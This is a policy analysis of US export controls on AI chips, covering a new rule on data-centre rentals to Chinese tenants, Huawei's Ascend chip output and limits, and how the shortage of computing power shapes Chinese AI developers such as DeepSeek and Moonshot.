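Singapore's government had already said that it did not want to be used to get around US controls. In Thailand and Brazil, much of the Chinese demand at stake comes from ByteDance. In 2025 its subsidiary TikTok announced plans to invest $8.8 billion in Thai data centres and more than 200 billion reais in a Brazilian one. The exception for recommendation systems might cover much of TikTok's computing, but as written it applies only to the data-centre control, so a Brazilian operator serving TikTok would still need a licence to import the chips.

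The rule binds companies directly, but all five governments also have a reason to police them. BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and could respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the US export-control system.

### American companies, Congress and Beijing

The exemption for American buyers covers companies like Microsoft and Oracle, but they still need a licence to rent more than the threshold to a Chinese customer. The data-centre control reduces demand for Nvidia's chips from Chinese tenants everywhere. Morrison Foerster advised companies to consider raising concerns with BIS directly or through their trade associations, and identified the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as the main issues for comment.

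In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee, praised the rule for "closing dangerous export control loopholes". He also said that America's most advanced chips were not for sale to its "foremost enemy". Some members of Congress want to go further. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, noted an effort to add more export controls to the annual defence bill.

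If Beijing was relying on rentals abroad when it left H200s in a Hong Kong warehouse, the rule gives it a reason to reconsider.

### Is the rule too hard to verify?

Johari's complaint about records is fair for the Malaysian government, but the rule places most of the burden on operators, who know more. A data centre has to meter its customers to bill them, so it can tell how many chips each one uses. Large rentals are also expensive enough to justify a background check. At $2 per chip per hour, for example, 760 H100s would cost about $13 million a year.

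Finding out who is behind the customer is much harder. A Chinese developer could rent through a new company in Singapore with a local director, and that company could use a reseller. American investigators, who have powers that no Malaysian landlord has, have spent more than a year investigating Megaspeed, and its ultimate ownership is still in question.

The recommendation exception may be the weakest point. ByteDance uses AI chips both to recommend videos and to train language models. An operator can see that the chips are busy but may not be able to tell which task they are doing, especially since recommendation systems increasingly use the same kind of neural network as language models. To check, the operator would have to inspect its customer's software, which few customers would allow.

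The rule will probably stop companies like Tencent and ByteDance from openly signing contracts for tens of thousands of chips, which made up most of the reported capacity. It is less likely to stop a patient buyer with several front companies. BIS could check compliance more easily if it required operators, and not only exporters to American-owned sites, to report their large customers regularly. The Commerce Department proposed a similar requirement for American cloud companies in January 2024 but did not complete the rule before President Biden left office.

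### What it costs partner countries

Malaysia has a lot to lose. Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026) reports that the country approved 385.7 billion ringgit ($92.1 billion) of data-centre investment between 2021 and mid-2026. Data centres and cloud services made up nearly 44 percent of all investment approved in the first half of 2026.

Malaysia's approvals may have been slowing before the rule. Xinhua put approvals for data centres and cloud services at 95.8 billion ringgit in the first half of 2026, and *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) put them at 123.5 billion for the first nine months. If the two figures are comparable, approvals fell from an average of 48 billion a quarter in the first half to about 28 billion in the third quarter, though they vary a good deal from quarter to quarter. *Potential US curb damper on DC boom*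 (The Star, 2026) reported that the industry already faced doubts about financing and returns, and that projects relying on Chinese demand were especially exposed.

In November President Trump announced a separate plan to restrict American companies from building data centres overseas, which makes the effects of the rule harder to isolate. Kenanga Research, a Malaysian firm cited by Xinhua, estimated that the plan could affect about 10 percent of Malaysia's planned capacity. Analysts warned that the two measures together could lead to paused or cancelled projects. The halted loans do not necessarily mean that chip orders have been cancelled, and some of the loans may resume when lenders know how BIS will handle licences.

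This second plan also weakens the best argument for accepting the chip rule's cost, which is that the exemption would let Malaysia replace Chinese tenants with American ones. If Washington also discourages American companies from building there, Malaysia could lose both. Whether it does would depend on decisions that have little to do with diversion.

### Will customers move to Chinese clouds?

Chinese tenants who lose a rental in Malaysia may struggle to replace it with one from a cloud company at home, because Alibaba and its competitors are short of advanced chips themselves. That shortage is why Chinese companies were renting abroad in the first place. The Chinese cloud companies' foreign branches have the same problem, because they also need a licence to buy American AI chips. The shortage could also make it harder for foreign customers to turn to Chinese suppliers, as opponents of export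 controls often warn they will.

The warning is more convincing when applied to customers in the five countries. A Malaysian bank or university that cannot get Nvidia chips through a local operator could rent from an American cloud company, but some governments will want computing power under local control. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national project with 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips, though her office withdrew the statement within a day or so. Huawei's limited output made a large switch to its chips unlikely then, but long licence delays would make one more attractive, especially if Huawei has more chips to export in a few years.

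BIS could reduce this risk and still keep the control on Chinese tenants by approving reputable local operators quickly, but the agency is small and probably lacks the staff to do so. It is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and existing data centres must have their licences by 17 February. That leaves BIS four weeks after comments close to settle how operators should count their Chinese tenants and which sites are linked.

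## Huawei and China's home-made AI chips

Chinese companies that cannot buy or rent Nvidia's chips have to run more of their work on Chinese ones, which mostly come from Huawei. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the AI computing power that Chinese chip designers produce. Other designers include Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba. Huawei has been under American restrictions since 2019, longer than most of China's AI industry, so its Ascend chips are a good test of whether controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency.

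### The Ascend 950 series

Huawei's main AI chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C. The 950 series followed in 2026 in two versions with the same processor but different memory. The 950PR has cheaper, slower memory and is meant for processing prompts and for recommendation systems. The 950DT has high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and is meant for training and for generating answers. One of Huawei's chairmen described the plans for both versions in a speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025).

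| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (GB/s) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | 3,200 | 128 |
| Ascend 950PR | about 8,000 | 1,600 | 128 |
| Ascend 950DT | about 8,000 | 4,000 | 144 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 54,000 | 8,000 | 288 |

The 950 is a third slower than the 910C, the chip it replaced, by the measure in US law. The 910C contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950's two dies are about 400 square millimetres each. Epoch AI reports that TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, but that Huawei depends much more on SMIC for the 950's. It attributes the smaller size to SMIC having fewer losses when it makes small dies. However, the 950 has faster links to other chips and can calculate with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, which many newer models use.

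Nvidia's B300 has nearly seven times the TPP of Huawei's 950DT, and Nvidia's Rubin has more than 17 times. Even the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, has twice as much. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much processing per dollar but the same memory speed per dollar, so the 950DT is much more competitive for generating answers than for training.

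### Thousands of chips in one machine

Huawei compensates for its slow chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's NVL72 joins 72 chips in a single rack with copper cables. According to Xu, copper can connect two racks at most, so Huawei uses optical links, which turn electrical signals into light and back.

| System | Chips | Total TPP | What each chip can send (GB/s) |
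|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 with B300s | 72 | 3.9 million | 900 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 4.6 million | 400 |
| Nvidia NVL72 with Rubins | 72 | 10 million | 1,800 |
| Huawei Atlas 950, full size | 8,192 | 66 million | 1,000 |

In the first three systems, all the chips can send data at full speed at the same time. Huawei cannot do this with 8,192 chips. It connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system. Data going to a distant pod has to share links with other traffic, so a chip that sends 1,000 GB/s into the network may deliver much less to the other end.

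"Mixture of experts" models suit this design well. Each contains many specialised parts but uses only a few for each token. Huawei can spread the parts over many chips, which then exchange large numbers of very short messages. Epoch AI thinks good software could make such a system competitive for this work, but says Huawei has not published the network measurements needed to judge whether it would.

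Huawei has also simulated a cluster of 100,000 chips. 黄 (2026), in *首个采用NPO的昇腾960超节点来了！华为新款AI芯片将提前推出*, reported that in the simulation the chips did 2.75 times as much useful work in systems of about 4,000 as in ordinary servers of eight. Servers of eight are a weak baseline, because Nvidia's large customers already use racks of 72 chips.

The full Atlas 950 was due in late 2026. The machine Huawei exhibited in July was one of the eight planned pods, with 1,024 chips (董, 2026, *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布*). The older design is in wide use, with more than 1,000 systems built on the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

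The drawback of this approach is its high electricity use. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that a CloudMatrix 384 draws about 560 kilowatts, nearly four times as much as the NVL72 of the time, for about 1.7 times the processing, so each calculation takes 2.3 times as much power. The chips and the optical links both contribute to the difference. Huawei says that new optical parts will save more than 550 kilowatts in its next large system, about as much as an entire CloudMatrix 384 uses.

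### How many chips does Huawei make?

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output vary by a factor of four, partly because some count processor dies and others count chips. The 910C and the 950 each contain two dies, so a die count has to be halved to compare it with a chip count.

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Kessler of BIS, June 2025 | at most 200,000 chips | – | Statement to Congress, with no method given |
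| Bloomberg, September 2025 | about 300,000 of the 910C | 600,000 of the 910C; up to 1.6 million dies of all types | People familiar with Huawei's plans |
| Wall Street Journal | – | 1.5 million chips | Huawei's own expectation |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 chips | 1.5 million chips | Supply of memory |

Epoch AI worked out how many chips Huawei could equip from each source of memory in 2026:

- 750,000 950PRs, with memory that is not HBM
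- 430,000 910Cs, with HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or obtained from smugglers in 2025
- 240,000 950DTs, with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 950DTs, with newly smuggled HBM

A 950 has about half the TPP of an H100 and a 910C about three-quarters, so Huawei's output is equivalent to roughly 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's output for the year is equivalent to 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or at most 6 percent given the uncertainty. If Huawei makes 80 percent of the Chinese total, Chinese designers will together produce the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s.

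The agreement between Epoch AI and The Wall Street Journal is weaker evidence than it appears, because both figures depend on Huawei's plans. Half of Epoch AI's total, 750,000 950PRs, comes from a press report of what Huawei planned to ship. Epoch AI also calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. Fox News' *China’s routing of Biden in chip war with US* (2026) put Huawei's expected chip revenue for 2026 at $12 billion. For 1.5 million chips, that is only $8,000 each, which suggests that the total is too high or that the 950PR is very cheap.

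Kessler's much lower figure for 2025 may be a fair estimate of what China could make by itself. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The two million TSMC dies Huawei obtained before the end of 2024 were enough for a million 910Cs if every die worked. Much of the growth credited to Chinese industry in 2025 therefore came from stockpiled foreign parts.

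Huawei still cannot meet demand. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) described a "candid admission" of this at the company's September conference. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Huawei had put off selling the chips abroad, although by December its cloud business was bringing an Ascend 950 computing service to foreign markets.

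### What limits production

HBM is the scarcest input. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks in late 2024, before the American ban took effect, and Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent went to Huawei. A 910C uses eight stacks, so Huawei's stockpile was enough for about 1.3 million chips before manufacturing losses. Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026.

After that, Huawei will depend on smugglers and on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM capacity from only 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the best. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make the equivalent of about one million H100s in 2028 using only Chinese HBM. This is barely more than its total for 2026, because the new supply would mostly replace the exhausted stockpile. Huawei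 could increase the total by making more chips like the 950PR, which need no HBM, though its published plans do not include any after 2026.

Yield, the share of dies that work, comes next. If defects fall at random on a wafer, then:

share of good dies = e^(−defects per square millimetre × die area)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70 percent yield, which implies about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. At that rate, 18 percent of dies the size of the 910C's would work, compared with 35 percent of dies the size of the 950's. The smaller dies also fit more closely on the wafer, so each wafer gives about 3.3 times as many good ones. Each 950 die has a third less processing power than a 910C die, so a wafer of them provides about 2.2 times as much processing power in total. SMIC's real yields are secret, but the example explains why Huawei would launch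 a chip that is slower than its predecessor.

SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. SMIC's next process should increase that density by only about 20 percent. Production is growing faster than the technology is improving. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that three new factories would make chips for Huawei and that SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026.

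To go much further, SMIC would need EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China's government wanted working chips from the country's EUV prototype by 2028, but that people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese advanced lithography to be ready until after 2030. Huawei plans instead to stack one layer of circuits on top of another. It is trying this on phone chips first and does not plan a stacked Ascend chip before 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips in 2028, made with a far denser process.

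More HBM would help Huawei a great deal now, but by 2028 the slowness of its chips will matter nearly as much as its shortage of memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and gets 2.7 times as much processing from each gigabyte. That gives Nvidia nearly 200 times as much processing power in total. For 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much HBM and to get 9 times as much processing from each gigabyte, which makes the total gap about 100 times.

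CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* is even more pessimistic about Huawei, arguing that a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would still leave it below half of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's figures do not support so extreme a claim, since a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be the equivalent of 88 million H100s, close to what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

### A data centre in Inner Mongolia

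Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its size from satellite images of the rooftop cooling equipment, since nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. It excludes one zone with too few cooling towers for AI servers and estimates that the four remaining buildings have room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Coloured blurs in some images showed that fans were turning, and three of the buildings appeared to be in use.

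They then matched the opening dates with Huawei's estimated sales to work out which chips were inside, and arrived at about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest American site, has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, so Horinger has about 7 percent as much computing power. The 90 percent range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or 3 to 13 percent of Colossus 2.

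Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger, but neither is nearly as large as Colossus 2. Colossus 2 alone has about 40 percent as much computing power as ChinaTalk estimated all Chinese companies had at the end of 2025, including what they rented abroad.

The same research gives a rough comparison of energy use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 170 megawatts for the equipment in use, and its *Colossus 2* lists 946. Horinger gets about 480 H100s' worth of computing from each megawatt, while Colossus 2 gets about 1,180, or about 2.5 times as much. No outsider has measured the power use directly. Epoch AI estimates it partly from the chips' known efficiency, so the figures mostly confirm that the energy penalty SemiAnalysis found in one machine would carry over to a whole site.

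China can afford this inefficiency. Horinger would need about 100 megawatts less if it were as efficient as Colossus 2. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about $45 million a year, less than 1 percent of the $6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates the site cost. China also has plenty of power, so Horinger is limited by its supply of chips.

### DeepSeek's users on Ascend chips

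On 1 December 2026 the AI developer DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported that the system was already handling substantial traffic from real users. In a two-hour sample, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and answers then arrived at about 138 tokens per second. Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens of input.

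The chips could read a prompt that long in about a quarter of a second because they had to process very little of it. According to *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, 97.2 percent of the input was in a cache, where DeepSeek keeps the results of earlier processing, for example from previous turns of the same conversation. That left about 2,800 new tokens in an average request. The speed of the answers is more informative, since the chips have to generate those from scratch, and it is high enough for a commercial service.

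DeepSeek did not publish the same measurements for Nvidia's chips, nor the share of its traffic that runs on Ascend. It may plan to rely much more on Huawei. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) relays a report that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. That would be half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI thinks Huawei can make in 2026.

Training is harder. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. One reason is CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable". Huawei has since made much of CANN open source and changed the 950 to run CUDA-style programs more easily.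 In September 2026 it reported 5,200 monthly active developers in the CANN community and more than 40 models trained from scratch on Ascend. DeepSeek's published code will also help other companies use Ascend chips.

### Chinese chip policy before October 2022

China's government wanted the country to make its own chips long before the export controls, though critics often say the controls pushed China into it. In 2014 it set up a national investment fund for the chip industry with about 139 billion yuan ($22 billion), and in 2019 it added a second fund of 204 billion yuan. *Made in China 2025*, the industrial plan of 2015, set a target for China to supply 70 percent of its own core components and materials by 2025. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also notes that China's chip effort began years before the AI boom.

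State funding for chip factories had modest results. In 2021 factories in China made about 17 percent of the chips sold there by value, and Chinese-owned companies made less than 7 percent, according to the research firm IC Insights. Chinese customers still preferred imported chips when those were better.

Huawei launched its first Ascend chips in 2018 and 2019, and in 2019 it began research on the network that now connects them. This work predates the rules of October 2022, so it was not a response to them, but some of it was done under American pressure, because the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026) describes that listing as the moment many Chinese technology companies first understood that a supply chain could suddenly be cut off.

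### More money and captive customers

Funding rose after 2022. The third national fund, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), as much as the first two combined. Fox News reported that Huawei received billions in state grants after the controls. Hart reported a government plan to invest $532 billion over five years and reach 9,800 exaflops of AI computing by 2030 (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second). If officials are counting 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics usually do, the target equals the computing power of about ten million H100s, or more than eleven times that of Huawei's 2026 output.

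The change in demand was probably more important, and Huawei can now sell everything it makes. Chinese AI companies had little reason to struggle with CANN while they could buy an A100. American limits took away the best alternatives, and Beijing then discouraged purchases of the Nvidia chips that remained legal. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had also told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips.

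Those customers help improve the product by finding faults and suggesting changes. Epoch AI thinks this could become a cycle in which better chips lead to better models and more useful feedback. It adds that the cycle is at an early stage and that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

### Have controls sped up self-sufficiency?

Huawei has brought the 960DT, the successor to the 950DT, forward by nine months to early 2027. In August 2025 a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American limits, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. But weeks later Xu repeated in his speech that mainland China would lag in chip manufacturing "for a relatively long time".

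Limits on Nvidia's sales to China gave Huawei customers, but limits on foundries, chipmaking machines and memory made it harder for Huawei to supply them. The limits on supply had large gaps until December 2024, because Huawei could still buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and obtained TSMC dies through Sophgo.

While Samsung's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was available, CXMT had no assured customer for an inferior product. Now it has one, and its output is growing quickly, which has made China more self-sufficient in memory. The ban very probably led China to produce HBM sooner, but it also left Huawei with less HBM than it could have bought, so China has fewer AI chips.

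One can only guess how Huawei would have done without the controls, but with access to TSMC and Korean memory it would probably have stayed much closer to Nvidia. Its Ascend 910 of 2019, which TSMC made with a 7-nanometre process, had a TPP of about 4,100, while Nvidia's best chip at the time, the V100, had 2,000. These figures overstate how competitive the 910 was, because Huawei's software was poor and few people bought the chip. Seven years later, Huawei's newest chip has a seventh of the B300's TPP and is made with a process only somewhat denser than the 910's. Without the controls, Huawei would also have had to compete for customers, many of whom would have kept buying from Nvidia.

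Without export controls, China's chip industry might have developed in two ways. Huawei might have designed excellent chips that depended on Taiwan and South Korea, or Nvidia might have kept most of the market while Huawei remained a minor supplier. In either case, China would be less self-sufficient than it is now but would have much more computing power. Epoch AI's judgement that the controls made Huawei's progress "far harder, slower, and more expensive" fits a comparison with the first case well, while the claim that the controls sped up the replacement of foreign chips fits a comparison with the second.

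CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the purpose of the controls is to limit China's AI computing power and that restricting chips is only the means. On that view, a larger share for Chinese suppliers is an acceptable drawback as long as China's total computing power stays small. CFR makes a similar case against selling the H200 to China, arguing that three million of them in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

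The downside could grow later. If China made its own memory and chipmaking machines, and CANN matured, American export controls could no longer reach it, and it could sell to countries that resent them. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, took Huawei's faster schedule into account and still thought it unlikely to catch Nvidia by 2030. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for that year, Huawei produces chips equivalent to 12 to 18 million H100s. That is at most a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028, but up to twenty times Huawei's output in 2026. A supplier of that size could matter a great deal to buyers abroad even if it never matched Nvidia.

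## Chinese AI developers under limited computing power

Huawei makes too few chips to replace the Nvidia products that Chinese AI developers cannot buy, so those developers build and run their models with much less computing power than American companies have. DeepSeek, an AI company that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, drew wide attention to this in December 2024 with its V3 model. V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on many standard tests, and DeepSeek said training it cost less than $6 million.

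### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia could sell in China until October 2023. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down the training time and prices it at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
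| Training to handle longer inputs | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final training for conversation and reasoning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The total is enough to run all 2,048 chips for 57 days. DeepSeek stated that the total excludes earlier research and test runs on designs, algorithms and data.

Those omissions were probably large. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion, though he could not confirm the number. If the number was right, training V3 used 0.6 percent of the 438 million chip-hours that such a fleet provides in a year.

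V3 was still cheap for its time. Meta spent 30.84 million H100-hours on Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower quality, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That is 11 times as many chip-hours as V3 took, and V3's mixture-of-experts design could explain nearly all of the difference. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Llama uses all 405 billion, which is also 11 times as many, and both companies trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, so V3's main run needed:

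6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a thirtieth of the 10^26 operations at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. It also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and wrote software that hid most of the delay from the H800s' slower connections.

### Did DeepSeek prove that the controls had failed?

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 trained further with reinforcement learning to reason step by step. DeepSeek later put the cost of this extra stage at $294,000. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, and Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in a day.

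A chip shortage can slow an AI developer without stopping it. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". When DeepSeek later came close to the best American models without the best American chips, many people concluded that the controls had failed. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* argues more narrowly that even the most effective hardware controls cannot completely stop models from improving.

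Amodei argued that V3 was an ordinary point on a falling cost curve. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was enough weaker than the American models of a year earlier to halve the cost again. V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as they did. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, which fits his statement that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek, but independent work is consistent with his argument. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3's size and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported.

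V3 is weak evidence about the controls now in force, because DeepSeek probably bought its H800s before BIS banned them.

### How many months behind?

Analysts usually measure the gap between Chinese and American models by checking how much earlier an American model first did as well on the same tests. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

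The gap then seemed to shrink. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 with open weights. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cited an Axios report that American companies were using Chinese models because they were cheaper and, in Kimi's case, "just about as good". *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) also described Chinese developers as catching up. By October, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) put the American lead in research at a few months. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) forecast that new restrictions could result in a lead of up to nine months.

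These estimates mostly compare models that outsiders can test. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April 2026, and OpenAI cancelled a release in September over safety concerns. The gap between the two countries' best internal models may therefore be wider than they suggest. A single figure in months also doesn't show differences between tasks. Amodei wrote that V3 came close to the best American models on some important tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained much better at others, such as real-world programming.

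### Each country's share of computing power

American companies lead Chinese ones by much more in computing power than in model quality. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that the United States had 77 percent of the world's AI computing power and China 12 percent, a ratio of about six to one. Parrack put the ratio at nine to one in October 2026. If other countries' share has not changed since RAND's estimate, the United States now has about 80 percent and China about 9 percent. These figures are rough, partly because chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia may count as either country's.

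Parrack estimated that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. This ratio is smaller than the one between the two countries overall, presumably because American companies split their chips among more labs and many more customers.

A simple calculation suggests why such a large advantage produces a lag of only months. A developer with fewer chips can match today's best model later, once better methods have made that model cheaper to train:

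waiting time in years = ln(ratio of computing power) ÷ ln(yearly improvement)

The table uses Amodei's estimate that costs fall fourfold a year. In the second row, the Chinese developer also doubles its computing power every year, which makes the combined improvement eightfold.

| Yearly improvement | Wait if the rival has 3.5 times as much | Wait if the rival has 9 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 11 months | 19 months |
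| Eightfold | 7 months | 13 months |

The seven-month wait happens to equal Epoch AI's average, but the calculation is too crude to prove much. It assumes that new methods reach Chinese developers at once, and part of the fourfold fall comes from better chips, which they may be unable to buy. The calculation does illustrate how a developer that cannot add chips falls further behind those that can, even if it keeps all the chips it has.

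### Training, experiments and users

Limited computing power hinders a single training run least, because a company can prioritize that run or let it take longer. DeepSeek needed only a small part of its reported chip fleet to train V3. Limited computing power becomes a greater obstacle as models get larger. Moonshot wanted more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for Kimi K4, which it planned to make significantly larger than K3, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026).

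Developers also need chips for the experiments that produce better methods. Amodei wrote that most improvements are small and let a company get about 1.2 times as much from the same chips. Four such improvements together roughly double what a company gets from its chips, but finding them can take many failed trials. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) therefore argues that an advantage in computing power leads to an advantage in algorithms.

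Doubling a lab's chips less than doubles its research speed, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimated that 3.5 times the computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. That estimate could become too low as AI agents take over research work, because a lab with more chips can also run more agents.

Running a model occupies chips for every user and agent it serves. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote vast amounts to research. A Chinese company with a popular model may have to choose between serving customers and developing its next model. RAND argued that the chip shortage also keeps China from offering AI services abroad on a large scale and from supporting as many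 competing developers. CNAS (2025) expected the advantages of greater computing power to reinforce one another and the gap in capabilities to widen. Observers saw the gap narrowing a year later, which counts against that forecast so far.

Parrack argued that even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers. If China's total computing power is 1 and the American total is 9, and each country used 0.5 for research, the United States would have 8.5 left to run AI and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. Nine or 17 times as many AI workers would produce less than nine or 17 times as much, because companies would give them the most valuable jobs first. The additional workers would still matter for work that divides easily, such as searching software for security flaws.

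Other Chinese executives complain of shortages. One, at a large Chinese cloud company, described the effect of getting restricted American chips as "huge, really huge", according to Anthropic. Chinese companies have a reason to say this, since they want to buy more chips, but Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, describes the same shortage.

### Making up for missing chips

Efficient methods are the most durable way to make up for a shortage of computing power. On 23 November 2026 the Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. Z.AI says that a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion parameters. But American companies can copy any method that a Chinese developer publishes, as Amodei expected them to do with V3's methods, and use it with more chips. Efficiency therefore helps Chinese developers build better models with the chips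 they have, but doesn't necessarily bring them closer to the leaders.

Distillation is more useful for catching up. A developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This saves computing power because its model learns from finished solutions instead of finding them by trial and error. DeepSeek used answers from its own R1 series in the short final stage of V3's training.

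American companies object when competitors distil their models without permission. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fake accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, which suggests that distillation mattered more to some companies than to others. A developer cannot easily surpass the model it is distilling, and it still needs chips to train its own.

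Publishing a model's weights also helps a Chinese developer reach users it could not have served itself, because other companies can run the model on their own chips. In American data centres, these include Nvidia chips that no Chinese company could buy. AP (2026) reported in July that cheap, open Chinese models were gaining ground in the United States.

But developers earn little from open models, because others can run them without paying, and so have less money for chips. Anthropic reported that Chinese labs seemed to be moving towards keeping their best models private, and that businesses still used open Chinese models less than the leading closed ones. The Trump administration was also considering restrictions on Chinese open models after Kimi K3 came out, according to the Axios report that Zhang cited.

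### Moonshot's forecast

Two of these aids came under pressure in late 2026. American companies were getting better at blocking distillation, and the November rule required licences for large rentals of Nvidia chips abroad. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. The Reuters report *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), published in The Business Times, says the company expects this interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

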